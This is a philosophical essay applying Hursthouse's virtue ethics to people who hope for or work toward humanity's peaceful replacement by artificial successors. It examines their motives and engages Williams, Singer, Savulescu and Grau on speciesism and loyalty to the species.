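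### What people do about it, and why

A person can believe that replacement would be good without wanting it, much as a man can believe that his company ought to close the branch where he works. Someone who hopes for replacement reveals more of his character, because a virtue includes feelings as well as actions. He might also stand by while others bring replacement about, or work for it himself.

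His motives matter at least as much. According to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people might want humanity destroyed to get justice for past genocides or environmental harm, to end human suffering, to make a "fresh start" in which AI replaces us without our flaws, or to enjoy feeling power over everyone else. A peaceful defender of replacement may have none of these motives, or a gentler version of one of them.

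The table below assumes that replacement happens slowly because people freely stop having children. Killing people or crowding them out would be unjust whatever the motive.

| Motive | Believing it would be good | Hoping for it | Standing by | Working for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contempt for people | Bad judgment, probably caused by the contempt | A vice, in desire | A vice, in desire | A vice, and likely to lead to injustice |
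| Despair | Bad judgment | Bad judgment, though the desire may be kind | Giving up too soon | Bad judgment, and unjust if he overrides people who still have hope |
| Impartial concern for value | Perhaps a mistake, but no vice | No vice, if he still loves particular people | No vice | No vice, if he only tries to persuade people |
| Pride in what we have made | Arrogance, if he claims to know more than he does | Misplaced wonder, or no fault | Carelessness, if he has ignored the risks | Arrogance, and unjust if he gambles with other people's lives |

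Contempt is the easiest motive to judge. Suppose a man is pleased whenever he reads that birth rates have fallen, because he thinks people deserve to disappear. His desire is a fault even if he never acts on it. If his reason is that humans committed terrible crimes, he also wants to punish people who had no part in them. But we hardly need to appeal to the continuance of the species to criticise him, since he would have the same vice if he despised only his own village and wished it empty.

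Standing by is harder to judge, because most people could do very little to stop replacement. Hursthouse discusses a similar problem about medical experiments on animals. A philosopher who thinks the experiments are wrong can't stop doing them, since she doesn't do them now, but she can sign petitions, support pressure groups and vote. Hursthouse says these small actions call for "hope, patience, and modesty" more than heroic courage. If machines were crowding humans out, a dentist who signed petitions might be doing all that a good person in her position could do, while an engineer at one of the companies could do more.

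Someone who profits from the crowding out is in a worse position. Hursthouse says that a person can't think of himself as just if he scrupulously avoids owning slaves but enjoys the fruits of slave labour. Similarly, a shareholder who lives on the profits of a firm that prices families out of their homes can't excuse himself by saying that he never evicted anyone. But people who freely choose to have no children do each other no injustice, so a person who stands by has nothing to resist.

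### Despair, misanthropy and pride

Hursthouse discusses despair at the end of *On Virtue Ethics*, in reply to the view that human beings are by nature "just a mess". The reader's notes *A summary of Chapter 11 Objectivity* quote her as saying that this view amounts to complete moral nihilism. If no form of life suits creatures like us, anyone who flourishes does so by an extraordinary accident, including people who flourish at the expense of others, and it would be pointless to look for the traits that make a human being good.

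Hursthouse regards the belief that humans can live well as part of the virtue of hope, and she thinks that to doubt it is to give in to the vice of despair. She compares this belief to a scientist's confidence that the universe is intelligible, without which there would be no science. She admits that people have flourished only in "very small patches" of history, but blames this on their vices rather than on human nature. She grants that "despair and misanthropy are temptations", but says we should resist them.

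These remarks apply to someone who wants machines to take over because he thinks people will never be any good. He may only want the cruelty to stop, in which case his judgment is more at fault than his desires. His position is also unstable. If humans are too flawed to run their own lives, it is odd to trust them to design the minds that come next, or to trust his own opinion that those minds would be better.

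An objection in the notes is that Hursthouse can't prove the gloomy view wrong and rejects it for being depressing. This is slightly unfair to her reply to Williams, which is that thinking about how to live already assumes that living well is possible. That assumption could still be false. "Vice" seems a harsh word for the despair of a woman who has spent her life in refugee camps. Hursthouse could answer that a temptation may be so strong that we don't blame the person who gives in to it.

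Some people despair out of compassion. *Virtue Ethics and the Treatment of Animals* (Hursthouse, 2011) considers someone too tender-hearted to kill a bird that his cat has mauled. His compassion is not yet excellent, because a better person could quickly wring the bird's neck. A compassionate pessimist may think that humanity is in much the same state as the bird. But the bird is past saving and can't tell anyone what it wants, whereas most people aren't dying, can speak for themselves, and would object.

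Hursthouse hopes that human beings can live well, not that there will always be human beings, so someone can share her hope and still be content for humanity to end. Shiller, for example, claims that artificial creatures could live better lives than ours, which doesn't imply that we can't live good ones. Similarly, a woman who founded a village school can be proud of it and still be happy to see it close when a better one opens, without despairing of it or despising it.

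Pride in human achievements can also make replacement attractive. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a map of arguments about AI risk, records four speakers arguing that AI could carry life from Earth and the human legacy to other worlds. Two speakers make the related argument that AI could reduce the risk of extinction by spreading life, perhaps by placing human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule. A person can want such a legacy without wanting to be replaced, since they can also hope that there will be humans to open the capsule.

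Hursthouse, in *Environmental Virtue Ethics*, suggests that feeling wonder at the right things may be a virtue. In her view, someone who finds Disneyland wondrous but not nature has a misplaced sense of wonder. Works of art and philosophy can deserve wonder, so it isn't a fault to marvel at a machine that thinks. But people can take such wonder too far. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* mentions a 2015 attempt to found a religion called Way of the Future, devoted to worshipping a "Godhead" based on AI.

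Hursthouse describes arrogance as the undue assumption of dignity, authority, power or knowledge. An engineer who is certain that his machines would live better lives than his neighbours' grandchildren assumes a great deal of knowledge. He would need to know that the machines have experiences at all, and what those experiences are like.

A defender of replacement can reply that the people who insist on staying are the arrogant ones. Hursthouse denies that Darwin showed humans to be the top species, and she quotes the philosopher Stephen Clark's remark that we can call the dinosaurs failures once we have lasted a tenth as long. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks humanity must continue because it is the summit of creation. But recognizing that we aren't the top species doesn't make us competent to choose a successor, and a humble person would hesitate before making a choice that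 nobody could reverse.

### What one person may give up

The most serious defender of replacement thinks, without hating people or despairing of them, that better lives are possible and that we should make room for them. He can find some support in Hursthouse. She told Hooker that courage may require someone to die for an animal or an alien. In her work on animals, she says that an ideally virtuous person might sometimes give her life for an animal, and she praises the people who were then risking their lives to obstruct Japanese whaling ships. The defender asks why, if one person may die for one alien, everyone shouldn't make the smaller sacrifice of not having children so that billions of others can live better lives than ours.

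Hursthouse can't reply that human survival comes before everything else, because she denies that human well-being is the "top value" in virtue ethics. If anything is, she says, it is acting virtuously. She also follows Aristotle in thinking that a person should die rather than do certain things.

The same can be true of a species. Suppose the last humans could survive only by seizing a planet from peaceful aliens and leaving them to starve. A just person would refuse, and if everyone were just, humanity would end. Hursthouse can accept this, because justice passes her test by serving the four ends for the most part, and someone who would starve a whole people to save his own isn't just. So a good human being could knowingly accept the end of humanity.

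A virtuous person wouldn't have to welcome replacement. Copp and Sobel suggest that Hursthouse could call an act in a tragic dilemma right even if a virtuous person would rightly feel lasting sorrow at having done it. The last just humans would probably feel a similar sorrow. If one of them were delighted, we would suspect that she had never cared much for human company.

The aliens also differ from Shiller's successors because they exist and are about to starve. Courage needs a worthwhile end, and saving a life is a clear example, but if nobody builds the successors, no one needs saving. Shiller can answer that we already think it matters how well future beings will live, even when our choices affect who they will be. That is true, and it gives us a reason to improve the lives of whoever comes after us, but Shiller needs a further argument to show that we should arrange for a different kind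 of being to come after us.

It also matters who makes the sacrifice. Hursthouse imagines going into a burning building to rescue her cat. She says she can risk her own life on the grounds that it might not be worth much, but she can't risk anyone else's on those grounds. A species doesn't make decisions, so when humanity "gives itself up", some people may be deciding for others.

Hursthouse doesn't always require consent. In an overloaded lifeboat, she would keep the baby on board and have the adults draw straws, whether they wanted to or not. The defender can't extend this reasoning to humanity, because the people in the lifeboat will drown if nobody leaves, while humanity's staying puts nobody in such danger. Drawing straws is justified in the lifeboat as a fair way to share the danger. The objection from consent lapses if everybody freely decides not to have children, because each person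 is then giving up only something of her own.

A single person's sacrifice also usually leaves the species intact. A honeybee that dies stinging a bear protects a hive that survives her, but if every bee stung at once, there would be no hive left to defend. Readiness to die for others can be a virtue in human beings partly because other humans normally survive. A whole species that was ready to make way for anyone better off would die out when it met them.

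The defender's case would be stronger if the successors already existed. Suppose there were a million artificial people who could suffer and who needed the same electricity as humans. They would have claims on us much as the aliens did, and a just person would share with them. If there wasn't enough for everybody, a fair lottery would leave some humans and some machines alive. Justice might therefore require humans to be fewer or poorer, but it is hard to see why it would require that there be no humans.

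### Whether anyone could rightly see it as good

Hursthouse says that the characteristic human way of living is any way that we can "rightly see as good". A defender of replacement might say that he has thought carefully about it and does see it as good. He might add that no wolf could decide to make way for a better animal, so it would be a very human thing to do if people did it for good reasons.

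Hursthouse's quickest answer is that good reasons aren't enough, since a virtue must not work against the four ends. But it would be strange to call someone defective for being glad about replacement if they rightly see it as good. She could avoid this if there were never a good reason to act against the four ends. Copp and Sobel consider this possibility and find no argument for it in her book. Without an argument, the claim would rule out replacement by definition.

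Hursthouse would do better to test the belief against a decent person's other beliefs. The father can say that pain is bad for whatever feels it, that his daughter's life matters as much as anyone's, and that there could be many more like her. These reasonable beliefs support bringing her kind into the world, but they don't by themselves support our dying out, because her kind could also live well alongside us.

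To defend replacement and not just company, he has to claim that the world would be better with her kind in it instead of ours. Foot doubted that a state of the world can be good apart from any kind of being, and Copp and Sobel quote her view that things count as good or bad in relation to "some human concern or to the needs of a plant or animal". He could reply that replacement would at least be better for the successors, who would have more land and energy. But a family would also be better off with the whole street to itself, and nobody thinks this gives the neighbours a reason not to have children.

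The father could be right, since on Hursthouse's method people can eventually revise any of their ethical beliefs, and he might find better arguments than these. If he reasons carefully and is still mistaken, he is like a juror who weighs the evidence honestly but reaches the wrong verdict. She has made an error, but this doesn't make her a bad juror. His error would be a defect in him only if something like vanity or indifference to people had led him to it, or if he refused to listen to anyone who disagreed.

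### Creatures as good as ourselves

Copp and Sobel object that Hursthouse would fault us for not exploiting friendly, rational non-humans, which suggests that her theory protects humanity too well. They take her criticism of impersonal benevolence to cover any concern for non-humans that distracts us from doing our best for our own species. Suppose we discovered friendly, rational creatures on a moon of Saturn, and forcing them to work in mines would make human life longer and more comfortable. On this reading, someone who refused to enslave them would be a worse human being.

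This conclusion assumes that a good person must do as much as possible for the four ends, which the weaker form of the test doesn't require. If we left the miners alone, we would lose some comfort, but humanity would continue and its communities would still function. So the test allows us to be kind to them, though it may not show by itself that we must be.

Hursthouse can find the missing requirement in the virtues. She thinks philosophers waste their time trying to settle which beings have "moral status" before deciding how to treat them. We know that a person can be cruel to a dog because we know what "cruel" means, and we don't first have to decide whether the dog has moral status. Forcing frightened creatures down a mine is cruel in the same sense, even if they come from Saturn.

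Justice is harder for her to extend to the miners, because she says that if we are really strict about rights, we can be just or unjust only towards "human persons". That would be an odd restriction if the miners could make promises, plead their case and complain of being robbed. She was writing about dogs and hens, and she could easily drop the word "human", but her reason would be what the miners are like, not anything in the four ends.

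*Slandering Speciesism* points out that most people already think this way. They believe that being human is *enough* to make somebody their moral equal, but they don't believe it is necessary. Audiences can easily imagine the aliens in the *Star Wars* cantina as equals. The essay argues that if we met a species some of whose members could make agreements with us and claims on us, we would have to treat all its members as our equals.

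Hursthouse also denies that she ranks human lives above others. She says we aim at living good human lives because we are human and could not live any other kind of life. This doesn't mean that a human life is worth more than an alien's, just as a person's concern with how to live their own life doesn't mean that it is worth more than anyone else's. She adds that the good of other animals, and even of species and ecosystems, can be worth protecting for its own sake.

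These replies largely answer Copp and Sobel's example, but they also help the defender of replacement. If artificial people could be our equals, nobody can dismiss his concern for them as sentimental. And if Hursthouse can protect the miners by appealing to cruelty and justice, someone may ask why she can't protect humans in the same way, without appealing to the continuance of the species.

### The charge of speciesism

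Critics such as Peter Singer call it speciesism to prefer human beings because they are human, and compare it to racism. The charge matters here because someone unmoved by the continuance of humanity may think he has merely outgrown a prejudice.

Hursthouse replies that speciesism is more like "familyism" than racism. By familyism she means distinguishing between one's own family and others, and sometimes preferring one's own. It is wrong when a mother covers up what her son has done, and right when she gives a birthday party for him but not for the boy next door. Preferring humans can likewise be right or wrong. It is right to leave a dog in a burning house to rescue a baby, but it would be wrong to leave it there to be on time for a party. She also borrows the philosopher Mary Midgley's argument that racists make a great deal of a trivial difference, whereas the difference between species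 is real and often matters.

This is a sensible answer to Singer, but it gives little support to the species end. A father who loves his family has reasons to feed his children and visit his mother. He doesn't seem to have the same kind of reason to make sure that there are still people with his surname in a thousand years, and he isn't a bad father if he doesn't care about that. If preferring humans is like preferring one's family, it gives us reasons to look after existing humans, but it doesn't obviously give us a reason to make sure that there are always more.

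Bernard Williams defended a human point of view in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) sets out the argument and defends it against Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu. Williams says that human beings "matter more to us", and that we have no other point of view from which anything could matter. He doesn't claim that humans have any special importance in the universe.

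Singer thinks we should care about features such as sentience or rationality instead of species. Williams asks why we should choose those features. If we choose them because they matter to us, being human matters to us too. If we choose them because the world is simply better for containing them, we are imagining that our abilities are "being cheered on by the universe". This is a good reply to a defender of replacement who says that intelligence is what counts, whoever has it, because he too values intelligence from a human point of view.

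A critic might appeal instead to an ideal observer who cares equally about everyone's suffering. Williams thinks that anyone who took on all the world's suffering would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that the observer would also feel everyone's happiness. Grau doubts that this would console the observer, whom he compares to the character in Dostoevsky who would refuse to create a happy world if it required torturing one child. Appealing to such an observer would do little to support replacement, since he would presumably want to end the successors too, unless they never suffered.

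Williams then imagines that wise and well-meaning aliens arrive and conclude that the universe would be better without our prejudices, or perhaps without us. He suspects that people who care only about features like rationality would have to collaborate with them. Most of us would think we could resist. Williams explains this by loyalty to our species, which he compares to a people's loyalty to its culture. He admits that leaders have often used such loyalty to justify lies and violence.

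Singer answers that we should take the side that does what is right, even against our own species. Savulescu says that self-interest can justify resisting, but also that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". Grau objects that the appeal to self-interest doesn't address Williams's question, which was whether resistance could be *morally* justified.

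In most versions of the story, justice gives a simpler moral justification for resisting than loyalty does. The aliens propose to kill people or to alter their minds without permission, and justice forbids both. A human who helped them would be betraying his neighbours. To test whether species loyalty adds anything, we have to suppose that the aliens only make a good case for leaving them the planet and that everyone else freely accepts it. It is much less clear whom the collaborator would then be betraying.

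Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary. He imagines discovering that half of the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind, so he concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau answers that we would still think of our silicon neighbours as human, because the ordinary idea of a human being has little to do with chemistry or genes. This seems right if the silicon people had mothers, went to school and buried their grandparents. It also fits the view that continuing the species means continuing a way of life. But it helps the father's case, because his daughter may live so much like a human that other people come to think of her as one. If they are right, leaving the world to people like her would not end the human species in the sense that matters to Hursthouse.

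Kieran Setiya also defends a view he calls humanism, which holds that the rest of us have a reason to care about somebody because they are human. This is easiest to accept about people who exist or will exist. We can owe a stranger help because she is human without owing it to anyone to make sure that more people exist. Grau argues that being human can matter morally, but he doesn't try to decide when or how much, and he allows that a non-human animal might sometimes matter as much as a human or more.

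Williams shows that there is nothing irrational or disgraceful about being loyal to humanity. To show that the father has a defect, Hursthouse would need the stronger claim that lacking this loyalty is a fault, and Williams is a poor source for that. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach it by sound deliberation from what he already cares about. This includes the father's loyalties and projects as well as his present desires, and imagination can change what he cares about. Reading history or spending a week with his grandparents might lead him to want humanity to continue. But if he does all this and still feels no loyalty to the species, Williams would have to say that he has no reason to want it to continue. Hursthouse and Foot don't think that reasons depend on a person's motives in this way, so they can say that he is overlooking a reason, but they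 would still have to explain what it is.
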